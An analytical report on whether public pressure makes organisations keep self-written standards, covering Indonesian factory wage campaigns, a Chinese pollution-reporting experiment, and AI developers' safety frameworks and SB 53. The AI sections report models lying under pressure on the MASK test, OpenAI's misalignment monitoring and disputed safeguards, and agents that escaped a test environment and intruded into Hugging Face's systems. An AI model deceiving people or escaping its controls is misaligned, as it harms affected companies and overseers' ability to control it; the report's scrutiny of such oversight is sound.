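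The main competing explanation is the minimum wage, which doubled in real terms. Clothing and shoe exporters paid low wages in 1990, so a higher legal minimum would have raised their wages more than those of other exporters even without activist pressure. Harrison and Scorse therefore controlled for the gap between each factory's 1990 wage and the 1996 minimum, along with size, investment, productivity and workers' education. In the 2004 paper, wages at foreign-owned and exporting factories in the targeted industries still grew 12 to 17 percentage points more than elsewhere.

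The 2005 paper makes a closer comparison, between foreign-owned and exporting factories in the districts where activists concentrated their efforts and similar clothing, textile and shoe factories in other districts. Real wages in the targeted districts rose by an extra 20 to 25 per cent. The minimum wage raised real wages throughout manufacturing by about 25 per cent, although Harrison and Scorse put this at 35 per cent in the abstract.

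Skilled workers did not get the same extra wage increase, so a general boom in clothing exports is a less likely cause. Factories also did not cut other benefits to pay for the increases.

Foreign pressure also helped to raise the minimum wage. Between 1987 and 1995, American groups filed seven petitions asking the US government to withdraw Indonesia's trade privileges because the country was not enforcing its own labour laws. Indonesia responded mainly by raising the minimum wage, which the petitions had not asked for, and avoided broader reforms such as stronger rights to organise. If activists helped cause the increase, the comparison between factories understates the activists' total effect.

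The effect of foreign campaigns is harder to separate from that of local workers. The Clean Clothes Campaign, an international network that might be expected to credit outside campaigns, says they played a supporting role in Indonesia's gains in the 1990s, which it attributes largely to legal changes and labour organising inside the country. If workers also went on strike more often in the districts that foreign activists targeted, their strikes account for some of the extra 20 to 25 per cent. The study is good evidence that pressure raised wages, but weaker evidence that the pressure came from foreign activists.

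### Jobs, profits and closures

The 2010 article found no significant effect of the campaigns on employment, although critics had warned that higher wages would lead to job losses. It also found lower investment, falling profits and a higher risk of closure for smaller factories. In the 2004 version, growth at the surviving factories made up for the jobs lost in closures, though the new jobs may have gone to different workers. The higher minimum wage, unlike the campaigns, cut unskilled employment by as much as 10 percentage points.

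Evidence from other countries is mixed. Robertson, Brown and Dehejia (2016), in *Working Conditions and Factory Survival*, studied Cambodian clothing factories that International Labour Organization inspectors visited unannounced. About 41 per cent of the factories closed during the study, but those that improved conditions were no more likely to close than the others, and those that improved pay were more likely to survive. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* examined Bangladesh after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013 and brands signed two safety agreements. It estimates that by 2017 the garment industry employed 28.3 per cent fewer people than it otherwise would have. Some of that loss may come from the disaster itself, which gave buyers a reason to avoid Bangladesh regardless of the agreements.

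### Company codes without a campaign

A code of conduct is meant to remain effective after press coverage ends. Brands set up compliance departments, audited their suppliers and ranked them. After this system was in place, China Labor Watch, a campaign group, investigated suppliers in China and found some improvements, but also excessive hours and extremely low wages.

A comparison of 192 unionised factories in Indonesia, summarised by Harvard Business School, found that factories under a buyer's code had fewer health and safety problems than the others. They were also less likely to pay wages late and more likely to give permanent workers a written contract. But the comparison found no significant difference in minimum-wage violations, discrimination or respect for collective agreements.

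This seems to conflict with the large wage gains of the 1990s. The codes alone may have had little effect on pay, and wages may have risen when campaigners were watching particular brands. Another possible explanation is that every factory in the later comparison had a union, which may already have been enforcing the minimum wage, leaving less for the codes to add. That comparison also covers only whether factories had a code, so it cannot show whether more or better audits would have helped.

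Buyers reward compliance to some extent. *Does Compliance Pay?*, which covers more than 2,000 factories in 36 countries, found that retailers bought about 4 per cent more a year from a factory once it complied with their social standards. Most of the effect came from clothing, where campaigners have been active longest. An extra 4 per cent in orders may pay for fire exits, but a large pay rise could easily cost more. *Nike supplier 'resisting pay rises' in Indonesia* (Marks, *The Independent*, 2013) reported that unions and activists had found at least six Nike suppliers resisting a new minimum wage, some two decades after the original campaign.

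### Reporting polluters in China

Indonesian campaigners chose which factories to target, so those factories may have differed from the rest in ways the survey did not record. Buntaine and his colleagues avoided this problem by assigning factories at random. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2022) gave the full design and results in a working paper with the same title as the later article.

China requires its largest industrial polluters to carry sensors that measure their emissions. The government publishes the readings every hour, next to each plant's legal limits. In 2019 more than a third of these plants still broke a limit at least once. The experiment covered all 24,620 of them from May to December 2020 and divided them into three groups:

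- **Control.** About one plant in seven. Volunteers did nothing when the plant broke a limit.
- **Private appeals.** About five in seven. A volunteer complained where the public could not see it, by direct message, website or hotline to the local regulator, by telephone to the plant, or by both kinds of call.
- **Public appeals.** About one in seven. A volunteer posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the regulator.

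Twelve graduate students, who did not know which group a plant was in, checked the readings for false alarms. They confirmed 5,366 violations, and volunteers filed 2,941 appeals. The public and private appeals used nearly the same words.

On an average day, 0.94 per cent of the control plants were over a limit. Private appeals cut that rate by about 24 per cent and public appeals by about 62 per cent. Public appeals also lowered the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2 per cent and chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, by 3.7 per cent. Private appeals had much smaller effects on both measures, and those effects could be due to chance.

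Almost all the improvement came from plants that had broken a limit in the weeks before the experiment. These plants spent more days at less than 40 per cent of the limit, rather than stopping just below it. They went this far below because complying meant turning equipment back on. Inspectors who took the researchers along on visits showed them that nearly all large plants already owned the equipment they needed, but some switched it off to save energy.

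Pressure on some plants might have drawn inspectors away from others, just as safeguards sometimes pushed risky projects to other lenders. To test this, the researchers assigned 95 per cent of plants to one of the appeal treatments in some cities and 70 per cent in the rest. Plants that nobody reported did not clearly pollute more in the heavily treated cities. Sulphur dioxide in the air there fell by about 3.5 per cent relative to the other cities, although this result is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

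### Why public appeals did more

The researchers paid a company to add about ten likes and shares to a random half of the public posts. Ordinary posts received fewer than one on average. The extra attention raised the chance of a reply from the regulator by about 40 per cent, from a base of 15.5 per cent, and the chance of a documented inspection by more than 60 per cent.

Local officials told the researchers that preventing unrest was one of their main aims, and that several bureau directors had lost their jobs because of unrest over pollution. Unlike a private complaint, a public post could attract a crowd. Threatening to take a private complaint to a higher level of government made no detectable difference. In separate records of ordinary citizens' complaints, several private appeals about a violation worked no better than one.

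Officials seem to have answered private appeals more often than public posts, while doing less about the pollution. They sent 1,161 responses to the 2,941 private appeals, or about 39 for every 100, far above the rate for public posts. Someone who judged the two methods by the public reply, the easiest of the five levels to observe, would therefore have favored the less effective one.

### How far this carries over to self-written standards

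The Chinese experiment is the strongest evidence that outside pressure can make organisations follow a published rule, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The environment ministry set a numeric limit for each plant, which the plant could not loosen after a complaint. Outside contractors installed the sensors, which were under camera surveillance. The local regulator could impose fines or a temporary shutdown, although heavy penalties required a warning and then a second violation on a later visit.

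An institution that wrote its own standard may be able to change it, control the measurements and decide whether it has complied. A plant that drew a public complaint could run its equipment or risk an inspection, but the World Bank, faced with complaints about its safeguards, could also rewrite them. Compliance may also cost an institution far more than the electricity to run a plant's equipment if it means cancelling a loan or giving up a profitable product.

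The gap between public and private appeals is also evidence about regulators more than about companies, because it shows that publicity can push a regulator to use powers it already has. Private calls to the plants worked about as well as private complaints to the regulator, but the plants' managers knew that a regulator could inspect them. The result therefore does not show that companies respond when no one can inspect them.

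Company codes come closer to self-written standards, but a brand enforces its code on its suppliers rather than on itself. In Indonesia, the targeted factories lost profits and some closed, while the brands could still buy elsewhere. A promise that limits the brand's own conduct would be a harder test of whether pressure works.

The companies targeted in these campaigns were also unusual. Research on the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s, described in *Study finds why some firms are 'named and shamed' by activists* (Grabmeier, 2014), found that activists were almost certain to target a large company with a prominent brand and a good reputation. The wage gains at these companies' suppliers therefore probably overstate what the same campaign would achieve against a company that few customers know.

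## Google, xAI and the White House commitments: AI promises without an enforcer

In 2023, AI developers began making public promises about their own conduct, whereas clothing brands' codes of conduct had mostly bound their suppliers. No regulator could punish an AI developer for breaking its promises.

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects took effect.

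A second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came from a May 2024 summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. The sixteen companies that signed, including Google and Elon Musk's xAI, promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to explain how governments and other outsiders took part in those assessments, and to publish safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. Only ten of the original sixteen are on the list, and IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung Electronics are among those missing.

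Each company could rewrite its own safety framework, but none could rewrite either set of commitments alone. Still, neither set had an office to hear complaints or a penalty for breaking a promise.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In August 2025, two years after the first companies signed, Wang, Huang and colleagues published scores for all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched what each company had published about itself up to the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers answered every question separately for each company. They agreed on about 76 per cent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague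 wording in the commitments.

The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which had signed a year later than most, came last with 13. The averages for each commitment were:

| What the companies promised | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
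| Research risks to society and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Have insiders and outsiders attack models to find dangers before release | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges and educate the public | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. The study's abstract gives an average score of 17 per cent for protecting them, but this counts Palantir as zero, while the detailed results give it full marks. The average is the lowest in the study either way. The highest average, for labelling audio and images, overstates how well the companies did, because half of them make no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. The other half averaged 84 per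 cent.

A low score may only mean that a company disclosed little. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, and a company that guards its model weights well has good reason not to describe how. Wang and colleagues gave a company that kept its safeguards secret a zero, the same score as a company that had none.

Some scores are probably too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child exploitation there. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, but they had commercial reasons to report this anyway. The study therefore cannot show how much the promises changed the companies' conduct.

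### How outsiders check

The World Bank's Inspection Panel can question the Bank's staff and read its files, but people who watch AI developers usually have to compare published documents. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, does this on its Watchtower website, where it records changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations. The Midas Project (2025) checked the Seoul signatories in February 2025 and found that most of them, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not kept every part of their promise.

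The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades the main developers in a regular index. In the latest edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the reviewers write that the companies' frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the texts of the frameworks and found similar weaknesses. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

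This kind of checking works well when a report is missing or a test result exceeds a published limit, but it can't show whether a company tested its model carefully. Most of the watchdogs want stricter regulation, so they have an interest in finding breaches, but anyone can look up the documents they cite.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had one of the better scores for public reporting in the White House study, which stopped at the end of 2024. On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro, then arguably the most capable model from any company, and published nothing about its safety testing. Developers normally describe how they built and tested a model in a document called a model card.

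The dates come from *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause the development of more powerful AI. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini said the company had not published a model card because it considered the release "experimental". On 9 April Fortune (2025) reported that the missing card appeared to break Google's promises to the White House and in Seoul. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and would publish a report. It did not answer questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had taken part in the testing.

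Google published a six-page card on 16 April, three weeks after the release. The card did not mention outside testers. On 28 April Google added that there had been outside testers but did not name them. It published a longer report in late June.

PauseAI's British members then emailed their MPs, and on 29 August the group published an open letter signed by 60 parliamentarians. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, the letter asked Google for three things:

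- to count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it;
- to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable;
- to name the government bodies and other outsiders that test each model, and say when they did so.

Google DeepMind, the Google division that develops Gemini, replied that it was keeping its commitments. It told Fortune and TIME that "UK AISI and other third-party testers" had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

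The lawmakers had a stronger case about the testers than about the late report. On the delay, PauseAI cites the Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment, which Google says it did. PauseAI claims only that the late report broke the "spirit" of that promise. The letter's first two requests would have closed this gap, because Google could no longer have delayed a report by calling a public release experimental. The promise to explain how governments take part in testing was much clearer, and Google had not answered a reporter's direct question about it.

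The clearest sign that pressure worked is that Google named AISI after declining to answer the same question in April. But its press statement gave no dates, so the public still could not tell whether AISI had tested the model before release. It is less clear whether pressure affected the card. The Fortune article may have hurried its publication, but Google was already saying that a report would come. Google added the line about outside testers after criticism of the card, but did not say why. It had announced the longer report in May, well before the lawmakers wrote.

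Google's later practice was better. In November 2025 it released Gemini 3 Pro and published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which separately assessed the model against Google's safety framework. In December Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outsiders that test its models, including Gemini 3. This partly met the letter's third request. The letter and new laws may both have contributed. The Future of Life Institute notes that the big developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached.

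### Did Deep Think need a new evaluation?

On 12 February 2026 Google released an upgrade to Deep Think, a Gemini mode for harder reasoning problems. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reported a score of 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro, the model covered by the November safety report, had scored 31.1 per cent.

Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any for the Deep Think upgrade. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the group's account of Google's two replies. Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, it added that it had carried out "additional safety evaluations" and that these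 confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the upgrade, Google released a new model with its own card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. Gallagher infers that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on this model all along. If so, Google's first reply was wrong, and the public used the new model for seven days while Google pointed to the evaluation of the previous one.

Google could argue that the increase was not material. The 31.1 per cent figure is for ordinary Gemini 3 Pro, not the previous version of Deep Think, so the comparison exaggerates what the upgrade added. The table in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think* also shows that the upgraded Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the same on a test that combines images and text, at 81.5 and 81.0 per cent. And a model that is better at puzzles is not necessarily better at helping someone make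 a weapon.

However, the clause refers to performance in general, not just to dangerous abilities. Deep Think's competitive programming rating was 3,455, compared with 2,512 for Gemini 3 Pro. Programming skill is relevant to cyberattacks, one of the risks Google's framework covers. On an ordinary reading, the increase in rating was material, and Google evidently thought some further checks were worth doing.

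Google's own practice also supports the complaint. It had published a separate card for an earlier version, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*. In November 2025, Google said in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that it was giving safety testers access to Gemini 3 Deep Think before subscribers. But "material" has no numerical threshold, much like "proportionate" in the World Bank's new rules, and nobody independent had to approve Google's interpretation before the launch.

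The complaint led to a statement that further evaluations existed, but it did not get those evaluations released. There is no evidence that it changed the text of the framework or made Google publish the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card any earlier; the card came out with the model. The upgrade was already public, so the complaint could not have delayed it. By then SB 53 required large developers to follow their frameworks, so Google's promise was no longer purely voluntary.

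### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI did not sign the White House commitments, so its first major promises were the ones it made in Seoul. It published a draft framework in February 2025, but the draft covered only future models "not currently in development". xAI then missed its own deadline of 10 May for a final version, as the Midas Project pointed out and Çelebi (2025) reported. In July it released its most advanced model, Grok 4, without a safety report. Nolan (2025) wrote that xAI claimed to have tested the model but gave no details. That month's index, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), urged the company to strengthen its draft and to publish test results in its next model cards.

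xAI did both on 20 August, when it published a fuller framework and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). The timing fits the idea that criticism helped, although xAI had already promised the framework and never said what prompted it to publish. Grok 4 had been in public use for weeks by then, so the card came too late to inform anyone's decision about the release.

xAI's framework (2025) set a numerical limit on dishonesty, which is unusual in such documents. To deploy a system, xAI required a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on a test called MASK. Testers put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then compare its answer with the belief it states when asked separately. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure. Grok 4 met the condition with a rate of 43 per cent.

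Six days later xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) for a new coding model. It reported that the model's dishonesty rate was 71.9 per cent. xAI suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, since it taught the model to answer every question that did not show clear intent to do something prohibited. The company wrote that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns", because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It did not mention the 50 per cent limit in the card.

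The limit made no exception for coding models. The card also weakens xAI's explanation, because in it xAI acknowledges that people could use the model for general chat and says it ran most of the same tests as on Grok 4 for that reason. Gallagher adds that coding agents, which act on their own, arguably carry a greater risk of escaping human control, the risk the limit was meant to address.

xAI did have a possible defence in its own text. The last part of the framework allows that, for a particular type of release, the expected benefits may outweigh the risks identified by one test. xAI did not cite this passage in the card. So the model clearly exceeded the limit, but whether xAI broke the framework as a whole depends on an exception broad enough to excuse almost any release.

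Enforcing the limit might not have made anyone much safer. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique published on the newsletter AI Lab Watch, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with misbehaviour that could cause a catastrophe. A model could also lie on 49 per cent of the questions and still pass. The writer noted that xAI had not replied. Outsiders could easily prove this breach because the limit was a number, but a numerical limit doesn't necessarily measure the right thing.

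xAI released the coding model despite the result, and the criticism did not produce a public admission that it had exceeded the limit. The scores of its later models were lower:

| Model | Date of xAI's card | Dishonesty rate | Published limit at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Under 50% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test | Under 50% |
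| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.9%, on a regraded test | None |

The drop from 43 to 27 per cent probably reflects a real improvement. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) tentatively attributes it to the model following instructions better, and does not mention the company's critics. The last figure is not comparable with the others because xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) uses a version of the test that no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role.

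The limit lasted ten months. xAI kept it unchanged when it revised its framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53 (xAI, 2025), but dropped it in the version of 30 June 2026. The framework now requires only that the company judge a model's risks "acceptable" (xAI, 2026), one of the words criticised as impossible to measure in the scoring of frameworks six months earlier. The new version also dropped a second limit, much more closely connected to catastrophic harm, under which models could answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

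xAI probably did not drop the dishonesty limit to get a particular model released, since Grok 4.20 had met it comfortably nearly three months before. The new framework borrows much of its vocabulary from a European code of practice, so a change of legal template may explain the rewriting better than the complaints do. Whatever the reason, another model with a rate of 71.9 per cent would no longer exceed any limit in xAI's framework.

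## OpenAI: a safety framework that a law requires it to follow

Since January 2026, a California law called SB 53 has allowed the state to penalise large AI developers that break their own safety frameworks. In February, the Midas Project, which also questioned Google's Deep Think upgrade, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's framework required. By September it had accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. California sued OpenAI in November, but over a security breach and under two much older laws.

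### What SB 53 requires

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) places its main duties on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model might do this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

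| What a large developer must do | Limits |
| --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework on ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and internal use of models | The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards |
| Follow the framework | The developer may change it |
| Publish a report no later than each new model, summarising its risk assessments and their results | The developer may remove trade secrets and security details if it explains why |
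| Make no materially false or misleading statement about following the framework | Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Loss of control usually counts only if it kills or injures someone |
| Send the state summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use | The public cannot see them |

A company that doesn't follow its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

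Only the state's Attorney General can sue for this penalty. Members of the public may report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 gives them no procedure for complaining that a company broke its framework. The Attorney General doesn't have to investigate or answer such a complaint. By contrast, the World Bank's Inspection Panel tells people who write to it whether it will take their case. Employees who work on safety incidents are in a stronger position than the public because they can take evidence of a violation to the Attorney General and can sue if their employer retaliates.

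SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework. The company has to review it at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version and a justification. The law sets no standard for how good the justification must be, so xAI could drop its limit on dishonesty six months after the law took effect, as long as it gave a reason.

The duty to report on each new model gives companies less discretion. Google's three-week delay in publishing a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably break the law now.

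OpenAI has similar duties elsewhere. While California was still considering the bill, OpenAI (2025) told the state that it intended to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI models, which it said already created many of the same requirements. A comparable New York law takes effect early in 2027, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian report based on Fortune's coverage. Until then, California is the only American state that makes AI developers keep their own safety promises.

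### Why the law leaves the content to companies

The main argument for letting companies write the rules is that the technology changes quickly. A law that listed tests in 2025 might have required the wrong ones by 2026, and a company can replace a poor test much faster than a legislature can. California's legislators also noted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, although not all of them reported enough. On this view, the law only needed to make companies publish their promises and keep them.

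Companies may also promise more than legislators would demand. OpenAI, for example, had promised in its framework to stop developing a dangerous model in some circumstances. SB 53 has no such requirement of its own, but it made OpenAI's promise binding without legislators having to agree on when a company should stop.

Critics reply that such a law requires very little. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that a company basically has to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it, which he thought made a violation especially embarrassing.

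The law may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks. California can penalise a company that promises a particular test and skips it, but it would struggle to penalise one that promises only to manage its risks appropriately. The lawsuit against the IFC over its loan conditions raised the same concern. When xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty, it removed a commitment that the Attorney General could have enforced. SB 53 provides no remedy for this. State officials must review the law's definitions every year, but nobody is required to review the quality of the frameworks.

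The defenders are probably right that legislators could not have written good technical thresholds in 2025. But their argument depends on companies continuing to make specific promises once a state starts penalising broken ones. The first complaint soon showed that it also depends on the Attorney General being willing to argue over what the promises mean.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous table

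On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work through long tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did so as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests.

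OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds, the lower of which is called High. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. If OpenAI uses such a model internally on a large scale, the framework calls for protection against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put this protection in place.

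OpenAI replied that it needed the protection only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The column on dangers does describe a second danger that arises "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", in which a model able to get around OpenAI's monitoring could leave the company unable to track other risks. OpenAI admitted to Fortune that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card.

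The Midas Project's reading fits the words of the table better. The safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy, but it does state other conditions. It requires protection against misuse for external deployment and against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI could have added a further condition there if it had wanted one.

OpenAI's reading fits the table's purpose to some extent. The last column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard is presumably meant for one of the dangers beside it. Protection against misuse addresses the first danger, people using the model for more and faster attacks. Protection against misalignment addresses the second. If that danger requires autonomy, a model without autonomy may not need the protection.

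Another table in the framework doesn't settle the question. Its entry on long-range autonomy requires a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model is High or Critical in any of the main risk categories. Read literally, this supports the Midas Project. But OpenAI had already treated other recent models as High in biology, so under the literal reading it would have had to write such a report for those models too. Either OpenAI had overlooked the rule several times or it had meant the entry to cover only autonomous models.

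Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the company still had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It said that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy in "proxy evaluations" and that its internal experts agreed, but also that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. OpenAI therefore treated the model as lacking autonomy without being able to fully rule it out, whereas it treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out.

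The system card also says that the model could make "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons" and was proficient in autonomous operations. The tests took place in simulated networks without active defenders, so they don't prove that it could carry out a real attack alone. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's conclusion about autonomy was a judgement that outsiders could not check from the evidence it published.

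The ambiguity would help OpenAI more against a charge of making false statements about its compliance than against a charge of failing to follow its framework. SB 53 exempts statements about compliance made in good faith, but not the failure itself, so OpenAI could have believed its own reading, said so honestly and still have broken the law. To prove that failure, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the framework required the safeguard, and would need evidence of how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against whoever wrote it. Doing the same with a safety framework would favour the Midas Project's reading, but SB 53 has no provision on whether courts should.

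OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by changing the framework first, as Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out. He also said the text didn't look ambiguous to him. SB 53 would have allowed the change, even if it weakened the rule. Instead, OpenAI gave its interpretation in a document released with the model. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

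### Two frameworks and a missing risk level

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, without withdrawing the first. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI's two frameworks sort dangers differently, as Capital describes:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First published | December 2023 | May 2026 |
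| Main risk categories | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Ratings | High and Critical thresholds | Levels one to three in each category |
| OpenAI's description | The basis of its approach to the most serious risks | How its practices line up with regulation |

The newer framework has the same four categories that the European code of practice singles out. Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to give every new model a level in each category, and the level determines which safeguards the model needs.

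The Midas Project found none of these levels in OpenAI's safety documents for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full release of GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework instead. The company denied breaking the law and said it invested heavily in evaluating risks and published the results in its system cards and frameworks.

OpenAI's defence works better for some categories than for others. OpenAI rated Astra's cyber abilities Critical, the highest threshold in the Preparedness Framework, and a reader could reasonably match that to a high level in the newer framework. But the Preparedness Framework has no separate loss-of-control rating that a reader could match in the same way. It covers parts of the subject under other headings, such as a model's ability to undermine safeguards.

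OpenAI might have broken the law in one of two ways. If it never assigned the levels, it didn't follow the newer framework. If it assigned them but kept them private, it may have followed the framework but still failed to publish the results of its assessments, which SB 53 requires when a new model comes out. The second argument is stronger for loss of control, which the law lists among its catastrophic risks, than for harmful manipulation, which it doesn't mention.

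OpenAI could answer that only the Preparedness Framework is binding. But SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and both documents appear to meet that definition. It would be odd if a company could publish a document to show regulators how it complies with the law and then treat the promises in it as descriptions that don't bind it. No court has yet ruled on this.

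The missing level doesn't show that Astra was unsafe. In its documents for the model, OpenAI discusses whether people can control Astra and describes a system that watches for misaligned behaviour in real time. The Midas Project objects that outsiders can't tell whether these were the safeguards OpenAI had promised for a model at Astra's level, because they don't know the level. Brittney Gallagher, a vice-president of the group, found this especially worrying because the missing level concerned loss of control.

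The Midas Project's complaint about Astra is much easier to prove than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. Anyone can check whether a safety document contains a rating from one to three, while the earlier dispute depended on how two columns of a table fit together. A complaint about a missing resettlement plan under the World Bank's old policy was easy to prove for the same reason. But the public could already use Astra by the time the Midas Project complained.

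### The promise to halt development

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a closed testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

A few weeks later, OpenAI had to decide what to do about a more capable model. Its Preparedness Framework classifies a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified safeguards and security standards strong enough for that level.

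On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. It had come to that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It added that Astra had played no part in the breach.

OpenAI paused only "internal activities involving Astra that do not yet meet these strengthened security control requirements". It described its measures as a way for further development to proceed safely. They included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and better protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. The announcement didn't list the paused activities or give a date for resuming them.

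Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on two phrases, the first of which is "cannot rule out". OpenAI had not concluded that Astra was Critical, so it could argue that the duty to halt had not yet begun. But it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because of the same kind of uncertainty, and applying the same caution to Astra would have triggered a halt in August.

The second is the condition that ends the halt. OpenAI only has to specify adequate safeguards, and it decides which ones are adequate. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. If OpenAI had already settled on its new standards by 7 August, it could pause only the work that fell short of them and still be consistent with the text. But the announcement says the company was still putting stricter controls in place, and doesn't say it had specified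 a standard for the Critical level. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped development until it had specified one.

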